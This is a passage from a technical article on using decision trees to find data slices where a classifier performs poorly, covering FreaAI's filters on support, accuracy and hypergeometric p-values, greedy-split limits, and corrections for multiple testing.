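The scikit-learn guide recommends balancing the labels before training if one dominates, for example by giving the rarer label more weight. If errors and correct predictions had equal total weight in the loan example, the tree would predict "wrong" in its worst leaf. The tree's accuracy would fall to 86%, because 60 of the 100 predictions in that leaf were right, but the slice would stay the same. A slice's error rate must still be calculated from the unweighted counts, because weighting raises the share of errors in that leaf from 40% to 83%.

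Ignoring a tree's accuracy removes a warning sign of overfitting. A tree that predicts errors well on the build set but badly on new data has fitted noise, and only the later checks on the slices can detect this.

### What one large tree hides

Chung and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the simpler approach, fitting a single tree to all the features at once. After the root splits on one feature, the tree has difficulty finding slices that depend only on another. The tree also divides the records into groups that don't overlap, so it can report at most one of two overlapping slices.

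Suppose the loan table also records age, and the 120 applicants over 60 account for 30 errors, an error rate of 25%. A split at 60 would lower the impurity by 0.0046, less than the split on employment, so the tree splits on employment first. This divides the older applicants between two branches. Each branch contains fewer of them, and a different feature may give a better split there, so the slice "over 60" may appear only in fragments or not at all. A tree fitted on age alone isolates this slice with its first split.

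Fitting separate trees also allows slices to overlap. A 62-year-old who applied online a year into a new job belongs to both "over 60" and "online and employed under two years". The search can report both slices in full because they come from different trees.

### When no first split helps

The greedy algorithm fails when two features matter only in combination. Here is another invented loan table with 1,000 records and 120 errors:

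| | Employed under two years | Employed two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 50 errors in 250 (20%) | 10 errors in 250 (4%) |
| Branch | 10 errors in 250 (4%) | 50 errors in 250 (20%) |

Online and branch applications each have 60 errors in 500, and so do the two employment groups. The difference *d* is therefore zero for both features, and neither split alone lowers the impurity from 0.2112. But splitting on both, in either order, would lower it to 0.1984. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or", because the error rate is high when exactly one of two conditions holds, in this case "branch" or "employed under two years".

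Whether the pair tree finds the two weak cells depends on the minimum fall in impurity required for a split. According to scikit-learn's *Help on class DecisionTreeClassifier in module sklearn.tree.tree*, a node splits if the fall is at least this minimum, which is zero by default. The first split therefore goes ahead even though it doesn't reduce impurity, and the second level isolates both weak cells. If an analyst raises the minimum even slightly to keep the trees small, the tree stops at the root and finds neither cell.

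Irrelevant features make it harder for a tree to find the relevant pair. Suppose a table has 13 yes-or-no features and the errors depend only on the combination of two of them. In a real sample, chance gives each feature a slight difference in error rates, so the first split is effectively random and has a 2 in 13 chance of using a relevant feature. With three levels of splits, any one path from the root has about a 29% chance of including both. A tree fitted to only the relevant pair cannot split on an irrelevant feature.

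Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) prove in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that, to find an XOR pattern among *d* independent yes-or-no features, a greedy tree needs a number of records that grows exponentially with *d*. An algorithm that could find the best possible tree would need a number that grows only with the logarithm of *d*.

Their condition for greedy splitting to work is the merged staircase property, which requires that the effects can be listed in an order where each one introduces at most one new feature. The first loan example satisfies it because employment has an effect on its own and the joint effect then adds only channel. XOR violates it because its single effect introduces two features at once. A weak individual effect helps little in a small dataset. In one of their examples, a feature needed for the first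 step has an individual effect of size α, and the number of records required grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to the exponential limit.

Tan and colleagues' theorem assumes that features are independent and evenly distributed, which they say is unlikely to be true of any real dataset. The theorem still supports using small feature sets, because limiting each tree to three columns keeps *d* at three, however many columns the table has.

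Numeric features make the problem harder even for the right pair. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) analyses points on a square divided into quarters, with diagonally opposite quarters sharing a label. No first cut lowers the impurity, so its position is effectively random. Two levels of splits separate the labels only if the first cut falls on one of the two lines through the middle. Otherwise, the second-level cuts fall on the middle line perpendicular to the first cut, and the tree needs a third level.

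The same paper measures what greedy splitting costs on real data. It compares ordinary trees with the most accurate trees possible, both with three levels of splits. These are some of the accuracies on the training records:

| Dataset | Features | Greedy tree | Best possible tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3 | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Bank | 4 | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Occupancy | 5 | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Avila | 10 | 53.2% | 58.5% |
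| Fault | 27 | 55.3% | 68.2% |
| Segment | 18 | 57.4% | 88.7% |

These trees predict ordinary class labels, so the figures are only a rough guide to error trees. The largest gaps occur in datasets with many features, but four columns are enough for a gap of five points in the Bank data.

One remedy is lookahead, which judges a first split by the impurity after the next one. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that looking two levels ahead recovers the XOR pattern where a greedy tree would first split on an irrelevant feature. *Breiman meets Bellman* tests a compromise that tries several promising first splits and keeps the best resulting tree. On the Bank data, it reached 97.1% accuracy with 271 evaluations of candidate splits, compared with 13 for the greedy tree and about 60,000 for the exact search. Using this compromise in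 the slice search would take about 20 times as much computation per tree, which is manageable for 377 trees but a serious burden for 366,275.

### How deep the trees should be

The number of features and the depth of the tree are separate limits. A condition such as "under two years" takes one split, while a band such as "age 33 to 64" takes two. A rule with bands on three features needs six levels, so a three-level tree can't express it. Extra depth doesn't necessarily make a rule harder to read, because repeated splits on one feature merge into a single range.

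Extra depth makes the leaves smaller. A tree with three levels has at most 8 leaves, and one with six levels has up to 64. With 64 leaves, the 14,653 census test records would average 229 per leaf. Statlog, a German credit dataset in the FreaAI experiments, has only 300 test records and would average fewer than five per leaf. In leaves that small, a single error changes the accuracy by 20 points or more.

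*WeakSpot*, a test in the model-checking toolkit PiML, fits a three-level error tree to one or two features that the user picks. By default, it ignores regions with fewer than 20 records. The scikit-learn guide also suggests starting with three levels, and with at least five records per leaf. These settings are sensible for a first run. An analyst who expects bands on two numeric features should allow a fourth level if the dataset is large enough.

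A minimum leaf size also affects where the tree can split. If a weak group has 15 records and each leaf must hold 20, the tree can only put the whole group in a leaf with at least five neighbouring records, which dilutes the group's error rate. Setting the minimum in the tree therefore differs from fitting the tree freely and discarding small leaves afterwards, because the algorithm looks for the best split that leaves enough records on both sides.

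### Categories coded as numbers

The trees in scikit-learn accept only numeric columns, and the FreaAI experiments treat every feature as numeric. This is harmless if the categories have a natural order, as levels of education do, but the numeric codes for unordered categories are arbitrary. In the census slice "education level 15 or 16 and relationship in categories 1 to 4", the two education levels are adjacent, but the four relationship categories may have nothing in common except consecutive codes.

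Suppose regions 1, 2, 3 and 4 have error rates of 20%, 5%, 20% and 5%. A single cut can separate region 1 from the rest, the first two from the last two, or region 4 from the rest. None of these groups regions 1 and 3 without region 2. More cuts can isolate each region, but the search then returns two smaller slices and uses up levels of the tree.

Trying every grouping soon takes a lot of computation. There are 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways to divide *k* categories into two groups, which is 7 for four regions but more than 134 million for 28 countries. Wright and König (2019), in *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests*, describe a shortcut for two-valued labels such as *Z*. At each node, the algorithm sorts the categories by their share of 1s and considers only the *k* − 1 cuts in that order. Earlier researchers had proved that the best of these cuts is also the best of all possible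 groupings. For the four regions, the order is 1, 3, 2, 4, and the middle cut gives the right groups.

The shortcut is risky in slice finding because it places the categories with the highest observed error rates next to each other, whether or not the differences are real. With 28 countries and 20 records from each, some will have many errors by chance, and the tree can group them all in one leaf. Deepchecks reduces the problem by merging rare categories into one called "Other", although this can hide a rare category on which the classifier really does perform poorly.

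Another option is to give each category its own yes-or-no column. Chung and colleagues describe an equivalent test that separates one value from all the others. The order of the codes then no longer matters, but isolating a group of several categories takes several splits. For a slice on one categorical feature, FreaAI computes the accuracy for each category without fitting a tree.

### Rules that reach into sparse regions

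Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data*, report that the numeric rules in FreaAI's slices sometimes cover ranges with hardly any records. This happens because the tree algorithm chooses a cut by comparing the labels on either side, regardless of how far apart the records are. It then puts the threshold halfway between the two values nearest the cut.

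The researchers demonstrate the effect with a regression tree on a feature that ranges from 187 to 711. No records fall between 469 and 666, a gap of 38% of the range. The tree splits in the middle of the gap, so its last rule is "above 567.5", even though all the records under that rule lie between 666 and 711. The rule would also apply to a new record with a value of 600, although the test data contains nothing similar.

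To fix this, they remove a gap from the rule if it is longer than a chosen share of the feature's range, and they recommend 10%. Removing every gap would fit the rules too closely to one sample. In the example, the rule becomes "666 to 711", which selects the same test records as before but covers less than a third of the width. They also trim empty margins on other features.

Trimming does not help if a few scattered records lie in the sparse region. In a sample of 1,000 people from the census data, most worked about 30 to 60 hours a week and only a few worked more than 90. The slice "age 33 to 64 and 41 to 99 working hours" includes people from both groups, but the classifier's accuracy on it mainly reflects those with more usual hours.

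Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues therefore suggest including density in the splitting criterion or searching only dense regions. They argue that any classifier's predictions may be unreliable in sparse regions, and that a developer of a spending model may worry more about errors on middle-class customers than on millionaires. They had not yet established whether errors tend to fall in sparse or dense regions. Searching only dense regions would also exclude rare cases, which can be the most important in a safety test. Trimming empty space is the better default because it makes the rule more precise without removing any test records from the slice.

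### Shrinking an interval around the dense values

FreaAI has a second way to find ranges on a single numeric feature, and it starts from density. A highest-density interval is the shortest range that contains a given share of the values. The heuristic works as follows:

1. Find the shortest interval that contains, say, 90% of the records, and compute the classifier's accuracy on them.
2. Shrink the interval so that it contains 85%, and compute the accuracy again.
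3. If accuracy has fallen, the smaller interval is a candidate slice. If it has risen, at least one of the two strips just removed must be weak.
4. After finishing with the densest range, remove it and repeat the procedure on the remaining records. Stop when about 10% of the data is left.

For one sound feature in the frog-call data, accuracy is 98.40% in the 90% interval, which runs from −0.077 to 0.273, and 98.58% in the 85% interval, which runs from −0.046 to 0.269. Because accuracy is higher in the narrower interval, FreaAI examines the strips at both ends that fall outside it. These figures imply about 5 errors among the 108 records in the strips, an error rate of 4.7% compared with 2% overall. The strips are worth checking, but five errors are weak evidence on their own.

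When values cluster around several peaks, the shortest region may consist of separate pieces. Ackerman and colleagues allow only one continuous interval, to keep the rule readable and to avoid overfitting. The heuristic works on one feature at a time, so to obtain a slice on two features, FreaAI takes a range or category it has already found and searches the records inside it using another feature.

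The trees usually produced more slices than the interval method. On the census data, they produced 35 significant slices on single features, compared with 25 from the interval method. But on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending from the news organisation ProPublica, the trees produced one slice and the interval method produced four.

The two methods also divided the same weakness differently. The interval method reported defendants with three, four and five earlier offences as separate slices, while a tree combined two to five offences in a single rule. Running both methods takes little extra computation, since the interval search needs only one pass per feature, but the results overlap more.

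### Stopping at three features

One reason to stop at three features is that people can easily understand a rule with few conditions, although Ackerman and colleagues give the limit as three or four features in their paper on density. Stopping at three also limits the number of trees, which sets of four would multiply by 32 for the mammography data.

Ackerman and colleagues were also concerned about fragmentation, the loss of records with each added condition, and their FreaAI results allow a partial test of this argument. This is the average number of records in the slices with p-values below 0.01:

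| Dataset | Trees, one feature | Trees, two features | Intervals, one feature | Intervals, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2,302 | 2,683 | 2,602 | 1,279 |
| Avila | 56 | 75 | 121 | 28 |
| Frog calls (families) | 55 | 71 | 109 | 13 |
| Statlog | 80 | 87 | 79 | 12 |
| COMPAS | 519 | 373 | 486 | 143 |

With the interval method, slices on two features are much smaller than slices on one, as the argument predicts. With trees, they are slightly larger in four of the five datasets. One likely reason is that a tree fitted to two features can choose new cuts instead of subdividing an existing slice. The significance test also removes many small slices before the sizes are averaged. Fragmentation is therefore a weaker objection to using more features with trees, at least when going from one feature to two.

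The published counts leave out three-feature slices, so they do not show what triples add. In a study discussed in a later section, no three-feature slices remained after filtering. For a table with many features, an analyst could reasonably start with single features and pairs, which need only 8,515 trees for the mammography data, and then fit trees to triples if time allows.

The limit usually makes problems that depend on four conditions harder to see, but doesn't hide them completely. Suppose a dataset has 1,600 records and four independent yes-or-no features, each of which divides the records in half. The classifier has an error rate of 60% on the 100 records that meet all four conditions and 10% on the rest.

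| Conditions in the rule | Records | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 210 | 13.1% |
| One | 800 | 130 | 16.3% |
| Two | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |
| Three | 200 | 70 | 35.0% |
| Four | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |

A search with three features finds a slice of 200 records with an error rate of 35%, nearly three times the average. A developer can then look for a fourth condition within that slice by fitting one small tree for each remaining feature. This two-step search does not work for a four-way XOR pattern, in which every combination of values for three features has the same error rate. Only a search that includes all four features together can find that weakness.

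## Selecting leaves by size, accuracy and significance

The trees produce candidate slices whether or not the classifier does badly on them. FreaAI keeps a slice only if it has enough records, low enough accuracy and a small enough p-value. Because a slice must pass all three filters, their order doesn't affect the result.

Let *N* be the number of test records and *R* the number the classifier got right. Let *n* and *r* be the same counts within a slice. The slice's support is *n*, its accuracy is *r*/*n* and its error rate is 1 − *r*/*n*.

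In the first loan example, *N* is 1,000 and *R* is 880, an accuracy of 88%. The tree on channel and employment has four leaves. Suppose that a tree on other features adds a small fifth one:

| Leaf | Support | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, employed under two years | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Online, employed two years or more | 400 | 30 | 92.5% |
| Branch, employed under two years | 150 | 15 | 90% |
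| Branch, employed two years or more | 350 | 35 | 90% |
| Small leaf from another tree | 20 | 5 | 75% |

### Minimum support

According to the text of the FreaAI paper, a slice needs at least two records or 0.5% of the number of misclassified records, whichever is larger. The paper's tables fit 5% instead. In the drift study, Ackerman and colleagues give the number of errors on the census data as 2,178 among 14,653 test records:

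- 0.5% × 2,178 = 10.9
- 5% × 2,178 = 108.9

The FreaAI tables list a minimum support of 108 for this dataset, which is the 5% figure rounded down. Judging from the tables, 0.5% is probably a misprint, though the text never mentions 5%. For the frog calls, with 41 errors, the minimum is two records under either reading, since 5% of 41 is 2.05 and 0.5% is 0.2.

With 120 errors in the loan data, the minimum is six records at 5% and two at 0.5%. All five leaves pass.

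Setting the minimum slice size at 5% of the number of errors excludes only slices that hold less than 5% of the errors, because a slice cannot contain more errors than records. The drawback is that this minimum becomes very small when errors are rare, which is when small slices are least trustworthy.

Other tools use a fixed minimum or, like SliceLine as described in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, take it as a parameter. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of software that extracts clauses from contracts, requires at least 30 contracts that contain a type of clause to measure how often the software misses it, and at least 30 without the clause to measure how often the software correctly finds nothing. Separate minimums are sensible because adding contracts without the clause doesn't improve the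 estimate of how often the software misses it.

The CUAD study describes its minimum as a screen chosen in advance, not as a sample size calculated for a given precision. The difference is large. The 95% margin of error for an error rate *e* is about

1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

If the true error rate in a slice is 40%, an estimate from 30 records is accurate to within about 18 percentage points, and getting within five points takes about 370 records. A minimum support of 30, or even 108, therefore removes the least reliable slices but does not make the error rates of the rest precise.

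### The accuracy threshold

By default, a slice's accuracy must be at least 4% below the lower confidence bound for the whole test set. A test set is a limited sample, so the classifier's true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower than the measured one. The lower confidence bound is the bottom of the range of plausible values. With a 95% interval, and reading the 4% as percentage points, the formula is

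threshold = *A* − 1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*) − 0.04,

where *A* = *R*/*N* is the overall accuracy. For the loan data this gives 0.88 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.82. The classifier is more accurate than average on three of the leaves, so they fail. The leaf "online and employed under two years", at 60%, and the small leaf, at 75%, both pass.

Using the lower bound makes the filter stricter for small test sets. With 100 loans instead of 1,000, the margin of error would grow from 2.0 to 6.4 points, and a slice would need an accuracy of about 78% or less to pass.

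A fixed margin of four points has very different effects on accurate and inaccurate classifiers. These are the lowest error rates that would pass the filter on the full test sets:

| Data | Overall error rate | Error rate a slice needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog calls | 1.9% | 6.5% | 3.4 |
| Loans (invented) | 12.0% | 18.0% | 1.5 |
| Census | 14.9% | 19.4% | 1.3 |
| Mammography | 41.5% | 49.6% | 1.2 |

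In the frog data, a slice can have three times the average error rate and still not pass the accuracy filter, whereas in the mammography data an error rate one fifth above average is enough. The strips that the interval method removed from the frog-call range would not pass, because their error rate was 4.7%. If errors are rare, an analyst may prefer to require a multiple of the overall error rate, such as twice the average, and use the other filters to remove slices with only one or two errors.

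The original FreaAI applies the filters to every node of a tree, not only the leaves. In the loan tree, it would report the node "employed under two years", which has 250 records, 55 errors and an accuracy of 78%, as well as the leaf below it. But the node is weak only because it contains that leaf. The other 150 people in the node applied at a branch, and the classifier's error rate for them is 10%, which is below average. The later version keeps only the leaves, so it locates the errors more accurately here.

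### The hypergeometric test

The last filter asks how often a random set of *n* test records would contain as few correct predictions as the slice. Imagine writing "right" or "wrong" on a slip of paper for every test record and drawing *n* slips without putting any back. The number of "right" slips follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the p-value is

*p* = Σ C(*R*, *i*) × C(*N* − *R*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*), summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *r*.

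As before, C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The numerator counts the sets with exactly *i* correct predictions and *n* − *i* errors, and the denominator counts all sets of size *n*. The test is called lower-tailed because it adds up the probabilities of *r* or fewer correct predictions, so unusually high accuracy never counts as evidence of a weak slice.

The FreaAI paper gives an example with 300 test records, of which the classifier got 230 right (76.7%). One slice has 21 records with 14 right (66.7%). A random set of 21 records would have about 16 right on average. The probability of 14 or fewer is 0.193, so nearly one in five random sets would have accuracy at least as low. In Python, SciPy's `hypergeom.cdf(14, 300, 230, 21)` returns this probability.

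The slice would pass the accuracy filter, whose threshold for this test set is about 68%, but it fails the significance test. The result changes if the slice is larger and its accuracy stays the same:

| Records in the slice | Right | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 14 | 66.7% | 0.193 |
| 42 | 28 | 66.7% | 0.076 |
| 63 | 42 | 66.7% | 0.028 |
| 84 | 56 | 66.7% | 0.009 |

The FreaAI paper gives about 0.04 for the slice of 42, but the formula gives 0.076. The probability of 27 or fewer correct is 0.036, so the published figure may leave out the observed count of 28.

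The small loan leaf has 5 errors in 20 records, where a random set would have 2.4 on average. Its p-value is the sum of these probabilities:

| Errors among 20 random loans | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.005 |
| 8 or more | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.081 |

The leaf is not significant at the conventional 0.05 level or at the stricter 0.01 level that Ackerman and colleagues use in their later version. The leaf "online and employed under two years" has 40 errors, whereas a random set of 100 would contain about 12. Its p-value is about 10⁻¹⁴, and it is the only one of the five leaves to pass all three filters.

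These p-values are calculated as if the analyst had chosen each slice before seeing the errors. But the tree algorithm looks for groups with many errors, and the search tests thousands of them, so some will pass by chance. Chung and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem with small samples. The next section covers corrections.

### Large slices and small gaps

The test favours large slices because chance has less effect on their accuracy. Among random sets of size *n*, the standard deviation of the error rate is

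√( *e*(1 − *e*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ),

where *e* is the overall error rate. In the loan data, this is 7.2 percentage points for sets of 20, 3.1 points for sets of 100 and 1.3 points for sets of 400. An error rate seven points above average is therefore unremarkable in a slice of 20 and almost impossible to explain by chance in a slice of 400.

As a result, even a small gap in accuracy can have a tiny p-value if there is enough data. Suppose a slice held half of the census test records, and the classifier's accuracy on it was one percentage point below average. The p-value would be about 0.0004, although few developers would care about one point. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. A large difference may also fail to produce a low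 p-value if the sample is small. The error rate in the small loan leaf is twice the average, so its p-value of 0.081 is a reason to collect more data, not evidence that the classifier works well there. If another 20 similar loans contained 5 more errors, the p-value would fall to about 0.015.

In the drift study, Ackerman and colleagues raise the same objection and consider Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions that does not grow with the number of records:

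*h* = arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂.

Textbooks usually double this value. The researchers suggest it for changes in how many records fall into a slice, but it can also compare the error rate inside a slice with the rate outside:

| Slice | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | p-value | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: online, under two years | 40.0% | 8.9% | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.38 |
| Census: age 33 to 64 | 20.3% | 7.3% | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.19 |
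| Census: half of the records (invented) | 15.9% | 13.9% | 0.0004 | 0.03 |

The age slice has by far the smallest p-value because it contains 8,538 records, but its *h* is only half that of the loan slice. The p-value is useful for deciding whether a slice's effect is real rather than due to chance, but it is a poor way to rank slices by severity.

The filters also exclude weaknesses that may be real. In the drift study, Ackerman and colleagues observed that the classifier's error rate on the census data was above average for people with the largest capital losses. They did not search for slices there because there were too few records for a significant result.

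### Results on seven prediction tasks

The FreaAI paper tested the method on seven prediction tasks from five datasets, with a random forest as the classifier under test. Three of the tasks use the frog calls, where the classifier can predict the family, genus or species. For each task, the paper reports how many candidate slices the trees produced and how many remained after the significance test. These are the results for four of the tasks:

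| Task | Candidates | Reported | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 321 | 306 | 95% |
| ProPublica (reoffending) | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| Anuran (genus of frog) | 2,332 | 1,640 | 70% |
| Statlog (credit) | 639 | 185 | 29% |

The significance test had the largest effect on Statlog, which has only 300 test records. The trees produced more than two candidate slices per record, and the test rejected 71% of the candidates. On the census data, it rejected only 5%, because a minimum support of 108 had already removed the slices most likely to fail the test. A higher pass rate does not mean that the weaknesses are more serious.

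The number of reported slices also depends heavily on the data. ProPublica has 23 and the frog genus task has 1,640, which is far too many to read.

Some of the census slices appeared in the first section with their support and accuracy. Comparing their errors with the number expected in a random set of the same size gives their p-values:

| Rule | Support | Accuracy | Errors | Expected errors | p-value |
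|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age 33 to 64 | 8,538 | 79.7% | 1,733 | 1,269 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| age 33 to 64 and 41 to 99 working hours | 3,019 | 74.9% | 758 | 449 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| relationship in category 5 | 692 | 69.9% | 208 | 103 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 40 to 43 working hours and work class in category 5 | 141 | 67.3% | 46 | 21 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| capital gains between 3,942 and 4,934 | 122 | 68.8% | 38 | 18 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
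| education level 15 or 16 and relationship in categories 1 to 4 | 122 | 68.0% | 39 | 18 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The three small slices have the lowest accuracy but the largest p-values in the table. All of the p-values are so far below 0.01 that the test hardly helps in choosing between these slices. The choice would have to depend on the number of extra errors and the size of the accuracy gap.

The drift study included a search for three-feature rules in halves of the census and frog test sets, but the hypergeometric test removed all of them. Of the remaining slices, 90% in the census data and 94% in the frog data used two features, and the rest used one. Halving the data makes small slices harder to confirm, so three-feature rules might pass the test in a larger test set.

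The FreaAI experiment cannot show how many of the reported slices, including the 306 on the census data, are correct, because nobody knows the true weak slices in these datasets. A stronger test would create known weak slices. For example, a researcher could change correct predictions to wrong ones for a chosen group, then count how often the search recovers that group and how many unrelated slices it also reports.

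The experiment also did not check the slices on new data. The p-values were computed on the same records the trees used to choose the rules, so they are probably too low. In their later work on attention rules, Ackerman and colleagues found that sets of slices captured errors much better on the build set than on the evaluation set. They suspect that the rules were too specific to the build set.

### Changing the thresholds

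For a slice of a given size, the accuracy and significance filters each set a minimum number of errors. These are the minimums for the loan data, with the accuracy threshold rounded to 82%:

| Records in the slice | Errors for an accuracy of at most 82% | Errors for p below 0.05 | Errors for p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 50 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 100 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| 200 | 36 | 32 | 35 |
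| 400 | 72 | 57 | 61 |

At the 0.01 level, the significance test is stricter for slices of up to 100 records, while the accuracy threshold is stricter for slices of 200 or more. Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore mainly removes small slices. To be selected, a slice of 50 loans needs 13 errors instead of 11, but a slice of 400 needs 72 at either level because the accuracy threshold sets that minimum.

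The accuracy margin has the opposite effect. In the census data, the threshold is about 80.6%, and the slice "age 33 to 64" passes with an accuracy of 79.7%. Raising the margin from four points to five would lower the threshold to 79.6% and remove this slice, although it contains 80% of the errors. With no margin, the threshold would be 84.6%, and the significance test would let through many large slices with gaps too small to matter. For example, the invented slice with half of the records and an accuracy one point below average would pass, since its p-value is only 0.0004.

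Raising the minimum support removes small slices, however badly the classifier fails on them. Raising it from 108 to 150 records would eliminate the three smallest slices in the census table. In the loan data, any minimum above 100 would eliminate the one leaf that passes all the filters.

Lowering the minimum support is riskier for accurate classifiers. A leaf that contains only two frog calls, both misclassified, has an accuracy of zero. The chance that two random frog calls are both errors is 41/2,159 × 40/2,158, or about 0.00035, so this leaf passes all three filters if the minimum support is two. In the loan data, the corresponding probability is 0.014, and a similar leaf fails the significance filter at the 0.01 level. So the analyst has to set a higher minimum for the frog data. A slice of 20 records needs at least three errors for a p-value below 0.01.

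A single record can decide whether a slice near a threshold is reported. Among 100 loans, 20 errors give a p-value of 0.0105 and 21 give 0.0047, so one more error changes the slice from rejected to accepted. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against treating such a cut-off as the line between true and false. An analyst can vary each threshold slightly to see which slices appear or disappear, and check those first on more data.

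## Separating real weaknesses from chance findings

The hypergeometric p-values of a tree's leaves are too small because the search runs thousands of tests and because the tree places each leaf's boundaries where errors happen to cluster. The usual corrections for multiple testing address only the number of tests.

### Thousands of tests

If a classifier is equally accurate everywhere, a test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With three levels of splits, each of the 377 trees for the census data can have up to eight leaves, for a total of up to 3,016. If that many leaves were tested, about 150 would pass at the 0.05 level by chance, and about 30 at the 0.01 level.

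*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) describes a slice finder for very large datasets but no correction for the number of slices tested. In one experiment on 3,918 census records, the tool tested 63,861 slices at the 0.01 level and reported 303 on which the model did significantly worse. Even if the model had no weaknesses, several hundred slices would be expected to be flagged by chance. The comparison is rough because the 303 exclude slices contained in other significant ones. Still, the length of such a list is a poor guide to how many weaknesses a model has.

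### Boundaries drawn around the errors

Shuffling the correctness labels shows the effect of choosing boundaries after seeing the errors. Suppose a table lists 20 loan applicants by age, and the classifier got five of them wrong. Shuffling the labels makes all 15,504 ways to place the five errors equally likely, so any link between errors and age is due to chance.

If a developer picked the five youngest applicants in advance, the chance of finding at least four errors among them would be 76 in 15,504, or 0.5%. But a search that can pick any five applicants adjacent in age finds such a group in 902 of the 15,504 arrangements, or 5.8%. The search would report a slice with an accuracy of 20% or less and a p-value of about 0.005, although the true probability of finding such a slice is nearly twelve times as high. With 13 unrelated features to search, the chance that at least one produces such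 a slice is 54%.

Nakamura (2026), in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes*, measured the effect for real decision trees. Each simulated dataset had 200 or 400 records, ten features and a yes-or-no outcome unrelated to any of them. An ordinary hypergeometric test of the tree's first split, at the 0.05 level, found a statistically significant difference in 91% to 99% of the datasets. For the settings with independent features, this works out to 21% to 40% for a tree with only one feature to choose from. So the false alarm rate is several times too high even for one small tree, before counting the other 376 trees.

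The measured accuracy of a leaf is also biased. *Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2021) fitted regression trees to simulated data and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the average in each node. The intervals contained the true average 88.9% of the time after one split and 64.5% after two. A slice that the search selects for its high error rate will therefore usually have a lower error rate on new data, even if the weakness is real.

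In the FreaAI paper, Ackerman and colleagues concede both problems. They note that a slice must contain every record in a range or category, so it is not a random subset, and its accuracy may typically lie further from the average than the hypergeometric test assumes. They leave corrections for multiple tests, which would have to account for slices that share features, to future work. They call the p-value an "initial sanity check" and say slices that fail it are "definitely not worth investigating further". The description of the p-value is fair, but the advice about failed slices is too strong for small ones, which can fail just because they have too few records.

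### Correcting for the number of tests

Four procedures are common. Below, *m* is the number of tests and α is the error level the analyst accepts, such as 0.05.

Under the **Bonferroni** correction, a slice passes only if its p-value is at most α/*m*. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below α, however the tests are related. With 3,016 leaves, the threshold is about 0.000017. In the loan data, which has 120 errors among 1,000 records, a slice of 100 records would need 27 errors to pass, compared with 18 for an uncorrected test.

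**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer slices. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/*m*, the second with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With thousands of tests, the thresholds barely change from one step to the next, so the gain is small.

**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported slices that are not really weak. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and reports the *k* slices with the smallest p-values. Here are the thresholds for five tests at α = 0.05:

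| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Slices reported | 1 | 3 | 4 |

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if no slice is truly weak, every reported slice is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting any slice. Benjamini-Hochberg is then as strict as Bonferroni, and it becomes more lenient only when some slices are truly weak.

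Its guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain positive ways. Slices don't meet this requirement, because the leaves of one tree divide a fixed number of errors, so more errors in one leaf mean fewer in the others. Duplicates cause a more practical problem, which is that they can make the false discovery rate misleadingly low. Suppose a search reports 95 versions of one real weakness and five false slices. The false discovery rate is 5%, but once the analyst merges the duplicates, five of the six remaining findings are false.

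Slice Finder uses **alpha-investing**, which tests slices one after another. The analyst starts with a budget of α, called the alpha-wealth. Each test uses up some of it, and each significant result adds some back for later tests. The procedure controls the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. Unlike Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg, it doesn't require the number of tests in advance. Chung and colleagues chose it mainly for this reason, since users can ask for more slices at any time.

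Slice Finder tests slices with the fewest conditions first and, among slices with the same number of conditions, larger ones first, on the assumption that real weaknesses will turn up early. Its "best-foot-forward" policy stakes the entire budget on each test. This gives the early slices the best chance of passing, but in the standard form of alpha-investing, the amount staked is lost when a test fails. A single large slice that narrowly fails could therefore leave no budget for the slices after it.

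#### The comparison in the Slice Finder paper

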